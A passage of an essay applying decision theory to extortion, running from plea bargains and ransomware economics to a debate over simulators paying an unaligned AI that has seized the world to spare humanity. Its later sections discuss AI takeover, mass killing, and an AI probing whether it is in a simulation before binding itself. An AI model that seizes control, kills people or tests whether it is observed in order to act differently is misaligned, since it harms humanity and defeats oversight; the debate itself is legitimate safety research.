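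UDT agents who all reasoned alike would refuse to plead guilty if each judged the policies as though he were equally likely to be anywhere on the list. Even the one who found himself at the top, facing ten years, would refuse, like the agent who pays in counterfactual mugging. A defendant using CDT would plead guilty as soon as he learned his place on the list.

The two-condition test gives different results for different defendants. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that prosecutors would not charge many defendants unless they expected them to plead guilty. For these defendants, the plea offer is extortion under the population version. The defendant at the top would have gone to trial anyway, so for him three years is better than ten. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar add that if plea bargaining ended, the state would probably pay for more trials or make them cheaper, so the baseline for everyone else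 may be worse than freedom. They do not conclude that defendants as a group lose from plea bargaining.

Defence lawyers have sometimes organised defendants to refuse plea deals together. A New York public defender said that local prosecutors had begun to treat forgery as worse than robbery, but quickly changed their minds when forgery defendants would not plead guilty to felonies. But a lawyer who runs such a strike sacrifices some clients for others, which conflicts with her duty to each of them. A Manhattan prosecutor predicted that a few stiff sentences would soon end such a strike.

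### Why ransomware survives widespread refusal

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs now skip the locking, and instead steal data and threaten to publish it. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, consider criminals who cannot tell which victims would pay more, and so ask everyone for the same sum. Their profit is

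(*p* − *c*)*Q*(*p*) − *F*

where *p* is the ransom, *c* is the cost of handling each payment, *Q*(*p*) is the number of victims who would pay that ransom, and *F* is the fixed cost of the campaign. The formula has no term for refusers, because leaving someone's files locked costs the criminals nothing. Alice pays $500 for each refusal and gives up when two thirds of her targets refuse. A ransomware gang with *N* victims breaks even when a fraction *F* / (*N*(*p* − *c*)) of them pay, and this fraction shrinks as the gang reaches more victims.

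A threat aimed at many targets can be profitable even if only a tiny share of them pay. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the CL0P gang buys a secret flaw in widely used software and robs as many of the software's users as possible at once. The flaw behind its 2021 campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, estimates that about 25 per cent of the more than 100 organisations affected paid. It also estimates that the gang probably made tens of millions of dollars, so one or two ransoms could have covered the cost of the flaw.

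In two campaigns in 2023, the share of victims who paid fell to just under 20 per cent and then to about 2.5 per cent. But the later campaign affected 2,000 to 3,000 organisations, so these estimates imply 50 to 75 payments, probably more than in 2021. In 2024, Coveware recorded no payments for the first time, among the cases it handled from a campaign that affected several hundred organisations. CL0P still tried again in 2025, with very poor results. Coveware expects extortionists to respond partly by going back to locking files, which puts more pressure on victims.

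Refusal has not yet made extortion rare. Coveware (2026) reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* that victims resolved nearly 80 per cent of incidents without paying in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the same quarter in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*. If only a fifth of Alice's targets paid, she would lose an average of $200 per threat.

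A high rate of refusal may mean that the criminals have chosen their price well. Suppose 40 per cent of victims would pay $300, 30 per cent would pay $350, and handling a payment costs $10. The gang makes an average of $116 per victim by asking for $300 and $102 by asking for $350, so it does better at $300, even though 60 per cent of victims refuse. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues show that if the number of payers falls in a straight line as the price rises, fewer than half of the victims pay at the most profitable price. A gang that meets more resistance can therefore reduce its demand instead of giving up.

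Ransomware victims tend to refuse together because they get similar advice from lawyers and security firms and have learned that paying often doesn't buy what the gang promised, not because they have adopted UDT. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) notes that the LockBit gang kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, thieves stole customer data from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group also had samples of it. A victim using CDT can refuse on these grounds alone. An adviser with hundreds of clients, or a government considering a ban on ransoms, can also use the population version under CDT, because its decision directly changes how many people pay.

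### Audiences and reputations

Alice may threaten a refuser even if she knows exactly who he is. Armstrong argues that whether extortion succeeds depends on its audience. He imagines an extortionist with twenty targets, who can make an example of one who resists to frighten the other nineteen. With Alice's figures, this would cost her $500 and protect an income of $19,000. It is worth doing if it stops even one other target from refusing, so she might even hope that somebody resists. Under the individual version of the test, she again threatens Bob whatever his policy is. Under the population version, she is still an extortionist, because if all twenty refused, there would be nobody left to frighten.

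Armstrong finds that the advantage shifts to the target when many extortionists face one target, such as a government that refuses to pay hijackers. Other potential hijackers are watching whether the government pays, while no other target is watching whether the hijackers carry out their threat. An audience also discourages people from repeatedly wrecking deals to get better terms, because business partners can avoid a negotiator with that reputation, whereas Bob cannot opt out of Alice's threats.

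A CDT agent can have reason to refuse a demand, because refusing can cause later demands to stop. Suppose Bob expects a series of $1,000 demands that will continue if he pays. If he refuses once, he will lose $10,000, but the demands will stop for good. Under CDT, he should refuse if he expects more than nine demands after the current one. Refusing in such a case is therefore no evidence that someone follows UDT or FDT.

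Reputation also has limits on both sides. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that a prosecutor can't become known for trying everyone who refuses a plea if everyone knows she lacks the money. Targets can look as if they are giving in when they agree to a demand for other reasons. A doctor in Finland described this problem in a comment under Armstrong's post. Patients' relatives sometimes threatened to complain unless the doctor sent a healthy grandfather straight to a nursing home. The doctor ignored such threats, but in a couple of cases the demands matched the doctor's own medical judgement.

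### Offers of trade to many people

A sender who makes a good offer to many people is just as unlikely to notice one refusal. If a bookseller posts a catalogue to every house in town, a household that never buys books will still get one, so under the individual version of the test the offer is made anyway. Under the population version, the dependence condition holds, since nobody prints catalogues for a town that never buys books. Only the loss condition prevents the test from classifying the bookseller as an extortionist. Pricing doesn't distinguish the bookseller from the ransomware attacker either, because the ransomware formula is the ordinary one for a seller who charges everyone the same price.

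Linked decisions matter more when people get the benefit before they pay. Suppose Alice can repair the roofs of 100 houses and then ask each owner for $1,000, which she cannot force anyone to pay. Each repair costs her $500 and is worth $10,000 to the owner. She will do the work only if she expects more than half the owners to pay. If 60 would pay, including Bob, he could keep his $1,000 and she would still repair his roof.

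Under CDT, Bob keeps the money once the work is done. Under UDT and FDT, his choice again depends on how many of the payers decide as he does. If there are 20, including him, their refusal would leave only 40 payers and Alice would repair nothing. Bob should pay, which leaves him $9,000 better off than without the repair. If there are only five, 55 payers remain and the work goes ahead, so Bob does better by keeping his $1,000. The same problem affects any insurance scheme that relies on voluntary payments, whether among neighbours or, as in one proposal about future simulators, among civilisations.

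## The case that rewarding simulators are offering a trade

The idea of insurance among civilisations comes from a debate about what would happen if an AI with goals unlike ours took over the world. Such an AI might kill everyone simply because it had other uses for the planet. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that people who avoid this fate in other possible worlds could simulate AIs like this one and reward those that spare their simulated humans. The real AI could not tell whether it was one of the simulated ones, so it would have a reason to spare its humans too.

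### How the proposal works

The simulators are the descendants of a civilisation like ours that built an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that does what its makers want. With its help they have spread across a large part of the universe. They use a little of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build their first powerful AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that is barely able to take over its world and hasn't yet built anything much smarter than itself. If computers can't run simulations that convincing, the simulators can let life evolve on real planets and watch it with tiny robots.

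When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them. The humans must be free to live on Earth for at least a billion years, and the AI may interfere only as much as needed to keep them from wiping themselves out. The AI can take as long as it needs to make these changes, but it must finish before it becomes much more intelligent or tries to find out whether its world is real.

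If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. It can do what it likes with them, within limits such as not torturing sentient beings. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, the simulators stop it and, at best, give it a server to run on.

The deadline matters because nobody will reward an AI that has taken over the real world. Once such an AI knew it was in the real world, it would have no reason under CDT to spare anyone, just as the hitchhiker has no reason to pay after reaching the city. The AI therefore has to bind itself while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation. It can then colonise the rest of the universe, growing more confident as it does so that nobody is simulating it, but by then it will have made itself unable to harm the humans.

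Matolcsi says what he personally would pay, though he stresses that the numbers are made up.

| What the simulated AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Spares the humans | 10 planets, less a deduction for those it killed while taking over |
| Spares them and also improves Earth in ways that he approves of and they don't mind | 20 planets |
| Leaves only some free human population alive | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs conscious copies of their minds in a virtual world | 2 planets |
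| Refuses | No planets, but usually a server to run on |

Despite the title of his post, Matolcsi says that the proposal involves no clever trick. People in lucky worlds save people in unlucky ones by giving up ten planets for each planet saved. He accepts that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being. It appeals to people who care much more about whether their friends and children survive than about a few extra planets in an enormous universe. An AI that only wants to make paperclips, the standard example of an AI with alien goals, values each planet as much as the last. Both sides can gain because they value planets differently.

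### Why Matolcsi denies that it is a threat

Nate Soares had argued that a smart AI would not give in to simulators who threatened it. Matolcsi thinks this may be right, and that threatening simulated AIs with torture would be wrong even if it worked. But he doesn't see how his own proposal could count as a threat. The simulators offer more than they ask for, so an AI with almost any goal should be glad that they run the simulations. They don't punish an AI for refusing, and they let it retire safely to a server. He wants every simulated AI to benefit from having been created, partly for moral reasons and partly so that decision theorists will not call the bargain a threat.

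The one-condition test still classifies the simulators' offer as extortion. They would give no planets to an AI they knew would refuse, and if they knew all AIs would refuse, they would have no reason to run the simulations. The offer therefore meets the dependence condition, as the bookseller's does.

The two-condition test also requires the loss condition to hold, which depends on how much the simulators ask for. But an AI that wants paperclips loses nothing by refusing, because it keeps everything it would have had if there were no simulators. This already distinguishes the proposal from extortion as Armstrong describes it, where refusing can leave the victim worse off.

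Matolcsi considers one kind of AI for which the offer might be a threat. This AI is miserable as long as any of the universe is not made of paperclips, and it wishes it had never existed, but it still doesn't want anyone to shut it down. It might regard the creation of simulated AIs like itself as a threat and refuse to give in. Matolcsi would not simulate such an AI, because he thinks simulators should create only beings that will end up glad to exist. He accepts that if an AI like this took over the real world, it could then conclude that it was not in one of his simulations, and it would have no reason to spare anyone.

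### How much the simulators must pay

Suppose an AI values planets equally wherever they are and adds them up across possible worlds, weighting each world by its measure, which is how much that world counts in the total. Let *p* be the measure of the worlds where humans succeeded and now run a simulation, and 1 − *p* the measure of the worlds where the AI has really taken over. For simplicity, suppose the humans in each successful world simulate one AI.

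If the AI has a policy of sparing humans, it gives up one planet in the worlds it controls and receives ten in the worlds humans control. It also gives up a simulated planet, but that was never worth anything. The policy therefore benefits the AI when

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If *p* is 20 per cent, the policy gains the AI an average of 2 planets and costs it 0.8. If *p* is 5 per cent, it gains 0.5 and costs 0.95, and the simulators would have to offer more than 19 planets to make it worthwhile.

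Above the threshold, the loss condition fails, so the proposal counts as a trade under the two-condition test. Below it, both conditions hold if we read them literally, because the AI would be worse off accepting than if it had received no offer. But a customer would also be worse off paying a bookseller $40 for a book worth $30 to them, and nobody would call that offer extortion. The argument for the two-condition test depends on the target doing better by yielding once an offer has arrived, whereas a customer who sees an overpriced book does better by walking away. The table shows how each target fares compared with receiving no offer, ignoring the small value of the server.

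| Offer | If the target accepts | If the target refuses | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $20 book worth $30 to the customer | $10 better | No change | Trade |
| A $40 book worth $30 to the customer | $10 worse | No change | Bad offer |
| Ten planets for sparing humans, *p* = 20 per cent | 1.2 planets better | No change | Trade |
| Ten planets for sparing humans, *p* = 5 per cent | 0.45 planets worse | No change | Bad offer |
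| Alice's demand for $1,000 | $1,000 worse | $10,000 worse | Threat |

A target needs no special policy for dealing with bad offers, because an agent following CDT, UDT or FDT will decline them anyway. If the simulators offer too little, the AI will not spare its humans, but the simulators have not threatened it.

### Whether more simulations help

Matolcsi wants to run so many simulations that an AI will think it is probably in one of them. If the humans in each successful world run *n* simulations and pay ten planets in each, sparing humans benefits the AI when

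10*np* > 1 − *p*

Here 10*n* is the total payment. A million simulations that pay ten planets each have the same effect as one that pays ten million. Matolcsi agrees that an AI that maximises its expected gains would be indifferent between the two.

Matolcsi still prefers a million small rewards, because the first AI to take over might not reason so consistently. Suppose *p* is 1 per cent. With one simulation per successful world, an AI that simply counts the places it might be will think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is in a simulation, and might ignore that. With a million, it will think the odds are about 10,000 to one that it is in a simulation. Running simulations should take few resources compared with the planets, so he sees no reason against dividing the reward this way.

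Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter on the post, replied that an AI that had conquered the universe could also simulate young AIs and reward them for pursuing their own goals without regard to humans. Bushnaq expects the bargain to depend only on the AI's chance of winning and on how much humans will give up when they win, so that humans with a small chance get a small share. Matolcsi answered that the reward takes more resources than the simulation. Some humans would give many planets to save Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally would never give more than one planet to get one, so it would struggle to outbid them.

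An AI also has to consider whether the simulators will pay. Once humans have survived, paying gains them nothing, so they are in the hitchhiker's position too. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, doubts that anyone today can bind people in the distant future. Dai compares Matolcsi's promise to a child vowing to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books, then ignoring the vow as an adult. One commenter suggested that an AI would put the chance of payment at one half. It would then expect five planets instead of ten, and *p* would have to be above one sixth. After the discussion, Matolcsi weakened his commitment, promising only to support the scheme if no serious unforeseen objection turned up.

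### Greenblatt's larger price

Ten planets may be far too little, because the AI could lose more than one planet by leaving people alive. The fastest way to colonise the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that three galaxies become permanently unreachable for every year of delay. Rival civilisations might also claim territory in the meantime. Allowing for both, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, which is still far more than ten planets.

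In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a version that allows for such costs. The AI keeps humans alive and happy at a cost of less than 1/100 million of the universe it controls. In return, it can expect to receive 1/million of a universe elsewhere. If the two universes have equal measure, it ends up with more than

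1 + 1/1,000,000 − 1/100,000,000

universes, compared with one if it kills everybody. The gain is tiny as a share of the universe, but it is at least 99 times the cost. If the measures differ and humans pay a millionth of each universe they control, the AI still benefits as long as *p* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

Greenblatt thinks the simulators would have to offer much more if they also wanted the AI to take over less violently, or if it was racing against other AIs and could not delay. The AI would also make most of its sacrifices during the takeover and just afterwards, when it may still be bad at predicting what distant humans would do. If it can't predict whether they would reward it, their willingness to do so can't influence its early choices. Matolcsi likewise doesn't expect his offer to prevent mass killing during a takeover, because an AI would risk part of a ten-planet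 reward for a better chance of winning the universe.

### Simulators with different motives

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation may not know the simulators' motive. That motive affects what they would do if they knew the AI would refuse, and therefore whether the dependence condition holds. The table evaluates the loss condition for an AI that wants as many planets as possible, and every reward in it is large enough to make up for what the AI gives up.

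| Why they act | What they do if they know the AI will refuse | Dependence condition | Loss condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to influence AIs | Run no simulation and pay nothing | Holds | Fails |
| For research, with a reward added to influence AIs | Run the simulation but offer no reward | Holds for the reward but not for the simulation | Fails |
| Out of kindness, by paying AIs to spare people | Pay nothing, and perhaps help in another way | Holds | Fails |
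| Out of kindness, by recreating people themselves | Recreate them anyway | Fails | Fails |
| As members of an insurance pool | Pay nothing to that AI | Holds | Fails |

The two-condition test does not classify any of these as extortion. For an AI that cares only about planets, the simulators' motive therefore matters much less than how much it would have to give up. The motive matters more to AIs that weigh outcomes by the number of copies that experience them, since they may count the simulation itself as a harm.

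Researchers would simulate the AI whatever its policy was, so even if it hated being in a simulation, it could not prevent this by becoming known for refusing offers. But researchers might also reward something different, or nothing at all. Matolcsi admits that an AI might think of so many simulators with different aims that it gave up trying to please any of them. He considers this unlikely because the successful descendants of people like us seem to him the most obvious candidates.

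Kind simulators may not need the AI's cooperation to save people. One commenter suggested that they could simulate many possible worlds, find people who were about to die and bring them into their own world. They would offer the AI nothing, so they would give it no reason to spare anyone. Soares thinks that distant rescuers might well prefer this to trading with an AI, because they wouldn't have to arrange a deal.

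### The insurance pool

Civilisations could also agree to rescue one another before they know which of them will need it. Greenblatt illustrates this with three inhabited planets of equal measure. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to an AI, and the inhabitants of each would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that keeps control will give resources to AIs that have taken over other planets, in exchange for sparing the inhabitants. If the AIs accept, people die only if all three planets lose control, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

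For the AIs, this is the same kind of offer as Matolcsi's. But the pool also involves an offer among the civilisations, since its members will not rescue anyone who would have refused to pay. This offer also meets the dependence condition, but it does not meet the loss condition if each civilisation, before it knows how it will fare, prefers to be in the pool. A civilisation that already knows it has survived would do better to keep its resources, as would the agent in counterfactual mugging who has seen the coin come up heads, but under UDT both pay.

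Soares objected that the pool would attract bad risks. He argued that nobody would share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour, and that competent civilisations would see ours the same way. Greenblatt replied that someone might still want to join such a pool at age ten, before taking up smoking. Soares was not persuaded that civilisations should ignore what they know about their own competence. He compared the pool to an offer that becomes void if you read the fine print, and said a competent civilisation would be right to distrust it.

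The pool also works badly if its members tend to fail together. If Greenblatt's three planets always shared the same fate, insurance would leave their chance of survival at 50 per cent. Soares expects failures to be highly correlated, because the difficulty of building an aligned AI is largely the same for everyone. Greenblatt answers that a few survivors would be enough. Even if alignment is very hard, he would expect more than one in 1,000 civilisations that now seem about as competent as ours to keep control. If each rescue took 1/100 million of a universe, one survivor could save 999 others with about 1/100,000 of its own universe, plus whatever margin the AIs demanded.

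Greenblatt guessed that such schemes had a 35 per cent chance of mattering, but thought kindness was more likely to save people. Another participant, James Faville, put the chance that insurance would save humanity at 30 per cent if nothing requiring fewer resources had already done so.

### Soares on the price and rival bidders

Soares accepts that an AI would take Greenblatt's deal if humans could pay enough. His main objection is that they probably can't. He relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches of different measure. If someone gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success, that figure may reflect their ignorance of an outcome that is already almost certain, rather than the share of branches in which humanity succeeds. If that outcome is failure, *p* could be tiny.

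If humanity could succeed only if 75 even-odds quantum events all turned out in its favor, the successful branches would have about one part in 38 sextillion of the total measure. Soares calculates that the survivors would struggle to get a single star for everyone else, even if they traded away all their matter.

Matolcsi doubts that success could depend on so much luck. He argues that if it did, Soares's own work on AI safety could make almost no difference, and Soares would do better to buy bed nets against malaria. Greenblatt developed this argument by supposing that Soares's existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by just one in ten billion. Small accidents decide who is born, so a few of them could produce another person like Soares, and 75 of them must be able to change that chance by far more than one in 38 sextillion. Soares agreed that this was very likely if the accidents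 began 50 years ago. He still guessed that it would now take more than 75 to save a world heading for disaster, but said he had not thought about it in detail.

Even on Greenblatt's figure, successful branches might not have enough resources to compensate an AI for sparing humans. If these branches had one part in ten billion of the measure, their inhabitants would have to give the AI more than ten billion planets to compensate it for one, which they could do. But if sparing humans took 1/100 million of a universe from the AI, they would have to give it more than 100 universes. Matolcsi replies that the relevant branches could include any civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same scheme, even if its history diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares answers that there may be more of these civilisations, but that they would also have many more doomed worlds to save and less reason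 to choose ours.

The survivors would also face competition. An AI in another doomed branch might offer to turn two of its own planets into paperclips if the paperclip-maker turned one of its planets into staples. If that branch had more measure than the humans', its offer could be worth more than theirs. Given all this, Soares suspects that humans would have to give up almost everything they had. Matolcsi doubts that many others would compete for Earth, since few would have anything there to protect.

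These objections concern how much humans can offer. If Soares is right about that, the simulators' offer is bad or a rival has made a better one, and the AI can turn it down without fear of what the simulators will do. Oliver Habryka, who also commented on the post, made the related point that humans who solve alignment can use their share of the worlds to rescue people elsewhere, but the trade doesn't increase that share, so it helps only to the extent that humans solve alignment somewhere.

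### Soares's concession and the sale to local aliens

Soares also objected that simulators would have to know which AIs had really taken over a world somewhere in order to reward the right ones. There are vastly more plausible AIs than real ones, so he thought simulators would waste almost all their resources on AIs that existed only in their simulations. Matolcsi was frustrated enough to offer a $100 bet, to be settled by judges. Soares conceded the point while the two were working out the terms.

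Soares now accepts that the simulators don't need to identify the real AIs. AIs as a group control more resources by accepting the deal if they can't tell whether they are real or simulated, and if simulated AIs have the same range of goals as real ones. Each AI can therefore expect to gain by accepting. Simulators could also find real examples by watching for nearby species about to build a dangerous AI.

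He still thinks the scheme amounts to a sale to local aliens. Suppose the simulators hide from an AI, wait for it to give one star to the species that built it, and then reward it with two stars. They could get the same result by introducing themselves, buying the species from the AI for one star and giving the species another. Either way, the AI gains one star, the species gets one and the simulators give up two. The disguise and the simulation make no difference as long as the AI can foresee that someone may want to buy the species and keeps it, or a record of it, for sale.

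Under the two-condition test, this sale would count as a trade between the aliens and the AI, but neither has to consult the people being sold. An AI could kill everyone, store scans of their brains and sell the scans to the highest bidder, and Soares thinks it is fair to describe that as the AI killing everyone. Some buyers might give the copies a good life, while others might want them for their own purposes, so he expects any such future to be strange rather than pleasant.

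Soares also doubts that reciprocity would motivate many of the kinder buyers. When people say they would rescue aliens whose own AI had destroyed them, they don't usually add that they would first check whether those aliens would have done the same, which sounds to him more like kindness than a contract. He did concede that his earlier arguments had wrongly implied that the share of aliens who would act out of contractual obligation is vanishingly small.

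Matolcsi would still both run simulations and buy doomed species from their AIs. An AI that had explored everything within its reach and found no friendly aliens would know it had nobody to sell to. But if it had committed to sparing its humans earlier, when it still thought it might be in a simulation, they would be safe anyway.

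## The case that rewarding simulators are making a threat

An AI that only wants paperclips doesn't mind being simulated, because its copies take nothing from it and may earn it some planets. Soares argues that the same scheme would threaten an AI that cares about its own experiences and gives an experience more weight the more copies have it. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he calls the simulators' proposal to such an AI a threat "in the technical sense". The simulators would have no reason to make the proposal if the AI were the sort to refuse, and the AI's experiences, weighted by copies, would be better if the simulators never made it.

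### Averaging over copies or adding them up

Whether Soares is right depends on how the AI combines the experiences of its copies. Suppose an AI that takes over the real world gets a whole universe (call this outcome 1), and simulators run 999 copies for every real AI, counting worlds by their measure. (If humans succeed in worlds with 20 per cent of the measure, this takes 3,996 simulations in each of those worlds.) As in Greenblatt's version of the deal, the real AI gives up one part in 100 million of its universe if it spares humans. Each simulated copy gets a millionth of a universe if it spares its humans and nothing if it refuses.

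| | Average over copies | Total over copies |
|---|---|---|
| No simulators | 1 | 1 |
| Simulators, and the AI spares its humans | 0.001001 | 1.000999 |
| Simulators, and the AI refuses | 0.001 | 1 |

If the AI cares about the average, the simulators cut its prospects from 1 to about 0.001. Doing what they want recovers only about a millionth, so the AI loses even if it complies. The simulators could prevent this loss only by giving every copy a universe, which is about what the real AI would have had.

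The simulators' offer meets both conditions for extortion, which puts this AI in Bob's position rather than that of a customer looking at an overpriced book. Once the copies exist, the AI does slightly better by sparing its humans, so it gives in if it follows CDT. But if the simulators knew that it would refuse, they would have no reason to run the copies, and its prospects would return to 1.

The averaging AI also has a much stronger case for refusing than Bob does. Bob should refuse only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that refusing will stop the threat. By the same formula, the AI should refuse if there is more than about a one in a million chance that a policy of refusing would prevent the simulations, because giving in recovers so little that almost any chance of avoiding the simulations is worth more.

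But if an AI adds up its copies' experiences, the loss condition fails and the offer is a trade. The simulated lives are extra, so they can only add to the total, and the AI ends up with 1.000999 instead of 1. It comes out ahead as long as the rewards together exceed what the real AI gives up. With 999 copies, each reward has to exceed only 1/999 of that sacrifice.

Soares doesn't say which kind of AI he means. His claim that the AI would be better off without the offer is true for one that averages and false for one that sums. The simulators run the same copies, give the same rewards and have the same motive in both cases. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether to compare populations of different sizes by average or total well-being.

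An AI values its life by averaging over its copies if it regards itself as equally likely to be any of them and asks how well it can expect to do. Matolcsi's design encourages this reasoning. He prefers a million small rewards to one large one because he wants to influence AIs that act on the chance of being in a simulation, and an AI that judges its own prospects by the same chances is averaging. For that AI, the harm the simulators do depends on the number of simulations, which makes no difference to an AI that counts planets. Before any reward, one simulated copy for each real AI would cut the average to about a half, and a million would cut it to about a millionth.

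### Making every simulated AI glad to exist

To avoid making threats, Matolcsi proposes that every AI should profit from being brought into existence, whatever it does. He mentions this when discussing AIs that only want to survive, protect their reward signal or finish some limited task. Such AIs have little use for another planet, so he thinks humans could ask them for much more.

An AI of this kind could hand its world over to a successor that shares human values, on condition that the successor protects it. The simulators would then guarantee its survival. If it only spared its humans, they would give it a 50 per cent chance of survival. If it harmed the humans unnecessarily, its chance would be at most 25 per cent. Suppose the AI would be certain to survive if there were no simulators, and there are again 999 copies for each real one.

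| What the AI does | Chance that a simulated copy survives | Average chance over all copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over to a successor that protects it | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Spares its humans but keeps control | 50 per cent | 50.05 per cent |
| Refuses | 25 per cent | 25.075 per cent |

A simulated copy with a 25 per cent chance of surviving may well be glad to exist, since otherwise it would have had no life. But an AI that averages its copies' lives compares that 25 per cent with the 100 per cent it would have had without simulators. Matolcsi's safeguard therefore works only for an AI that adds up its copies' lives. The simulators could remove the harm by guaranteeing survival to refusers as well, but then an averaging AI would have no reason to cooperate.

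The first row shows that an averaging AI can lose very little by complying if what it wants is easy to provide. If the successor would protect the old AI only 99 per cent of the time, handing over gives an average of 99.999 per cent, because only the real copy runs the risk. The proposal still meets both conditions for extortion, but refusing is the better policy only if the simulators mistake refusers for payers less than about once in 75,000 cases. If they err more often, even a UDT agent should hand over its world, for the same reason that it pays an unreliable blackmailer.

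Greenblatt conceded that simulating an AI that weighs its experiences by how many copies have them could be a threat, which he called unfortunate. He hadn't analysed the case and wanted to put it aside, but he expected that simulators could make a deal with AIs that are happy to be simulated as long as they get at least a millionth of the universe. An AI that adds up its copies' experiences might be happy with that, but one that averages them and could have had a universe would not.

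Elsewhere in the discussion, Greenblatt suggested that humans could predict an AI's behaviour without creating anything that has experiences. This would avoid harming an averaging AI, since no copies would bring its average down. But it would also leave humans without a way to reward the AI. An AI that cares only about its experiences gains nothing from distant planets unless a copy of it enjoys them, and an extra copy with a millionth of a universe brings the average down again.

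Simulators who don't want to threaten anyone could leave averaging AIs alone. A real averaging AI could then work out that it wasn't in one of their simulations and would have no reason to spare anyone, like the miserable AI that Matolcsi refuses to create. Soares argues more broadly that if the scheme works only on an AI with one particular kind of foolishness, somebody has to put that foolishness into the AI and make it last, and he doesn't see why this would be easier than giving the AI good values.

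### Committing before checking

The simulators reward only an AI that binds itself to spare humans before it finds out whether its world is real. Matolcsi lists several things that would count as checking. The AI might build successors clever enough to see through the deception, start colonising space so that the simulators had to simulate a much larger world, or run computations that it expected to take a lot of their computing power. It might even create a being that could never be happy, reasoning that kind simulators would not allow this. Matolcsi says he would stop such an AI before it succeeded and might not give it the usual server.

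One commenter thought that the simulators were exploiting what they knew, like someone who tosses a coin, looks at it and then offers to bet on the result at odds of 99 to 1. The comparison is fair if the simulators can choose when to reward compliance. If they reward every AI that complies, they can't use their knowledge to take only the bets they would win.

Soares had a similar suspicion about the insurance deal among civilisations, which he compared to an offer that is void "if you read the fine print". If someone will reward you only when your decision doesn't depend on a certain fact, they are asking you to give up the use of that fact, so he suggested comparing the reward with what the fact is worth to you.

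We can apply this to an AI that counts planets and can gain ten by sparing its humans. If humans succeed in worlds with 20 per cent of the measure, an AI that commits without checking gains 2 planets on average and loses 0.8, as before. If it could check whether it was in a simulation without a penalty, it would spare humans only in simulations, so the information would be worth 0.8. But checking forfeits the 2 planets, so the AI does better to commit. If humans succeed in only 5 per cent of worlds, the information is worth 0.95 and the reward only 0.5, so the AI should check. It does better to commit when the humans' chance of success is above one in eleven, the same threshold that made the original offer worth accepting. An AI that checks is no worse off than if there had been no simulators, so the rule against checking doesn't turn the trade into a threat.

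The rule is meant for agents that follow CDT, which would go back on the deal once they knew their world was real. A UDT agent chooses one policy for all its copies, so it would act the same way before and after checking, and humans who could predict its policy would not need to keep it ignorant. If an averaging AI follows CDT, the simulators can influence the real copy only because it doesn't know it is real. If it knew, it would ignore them.

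Soares made his remark about fine print in an exchange with Greenblatt. Soares had pointed out that competent civilisations could better estimate who would need rescuing by thinking a little further. Greenblatt compared this to a version of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor uses the 20th digit of pi instead of a coin. The predictor didn't know the digit when making the deal, but the agent could look it up. UDT was meant to handle such cases, and it advises paying even after looking. Soares answered that ignoring a distant digit of pi is harmless, but nobody should agree to ignore a fact closely tied to their basic ability to reason. He thought a civilisation's own competence was such a fact.

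Faville questioned this because the aligned AI that a civilisation builds, not the civilisation itself, would honour the insurance deal. That AI's reasoning need not depend on how competent its makers were. It could consider everything that had physically happened in another civilisation and leave out only the general truths needed to work out whether that civilisation would succeed. It seems easier for a young AI to set aside whether its world is real than to set aside its basic reasoning, since it can plan a takeover without knowing whether the world is real. But the answer affects almost everything it would do afterwards.

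Simulators could also interfere with the AI's thinking. Matolcsi suggested that when a simulated AI tries to calculate how likely humans were to succeed, the simulators could make it conclude that the chance was tiny. A real AI that reached the same conclusion could then no longer trust it. Matolcsi was unsure whether this would be ethical. Soares thought that intercepting an AI's internal checks would make trade harder and come close to a technical threat. Unlike someone who declines an ordinary trade, an AI that can't rely on its own calculations is worse off even if it refuses the offer.

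### Rival simulators

An AI that counts planets can treat rival simulators as competing buyers and take the best offer, but for an averaging AI, each rival adds more copies with poor prospects. If ten groups each ran 999 copies for every real AI, only about one AI in 10,000 would be real.

One rival is the AI itself. Bushnaq objected that an AI that has won can simulate its own past and reward its younger copies for ignoring humans. Suppose humans succeed in 1 per cent of worlds and run a million simulations in each. A young AI that counts its copies would then be almost certain it is in a simulation. But if the AI also runs a million simulations in every world it wins, only about 1 per cent of all its copies are in simulations run by humans. The young AI then faces the same odds as if nobody had run any simulations. Bushnaq adds that the simulations can be short and crude, as long as they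 fool a young AI.

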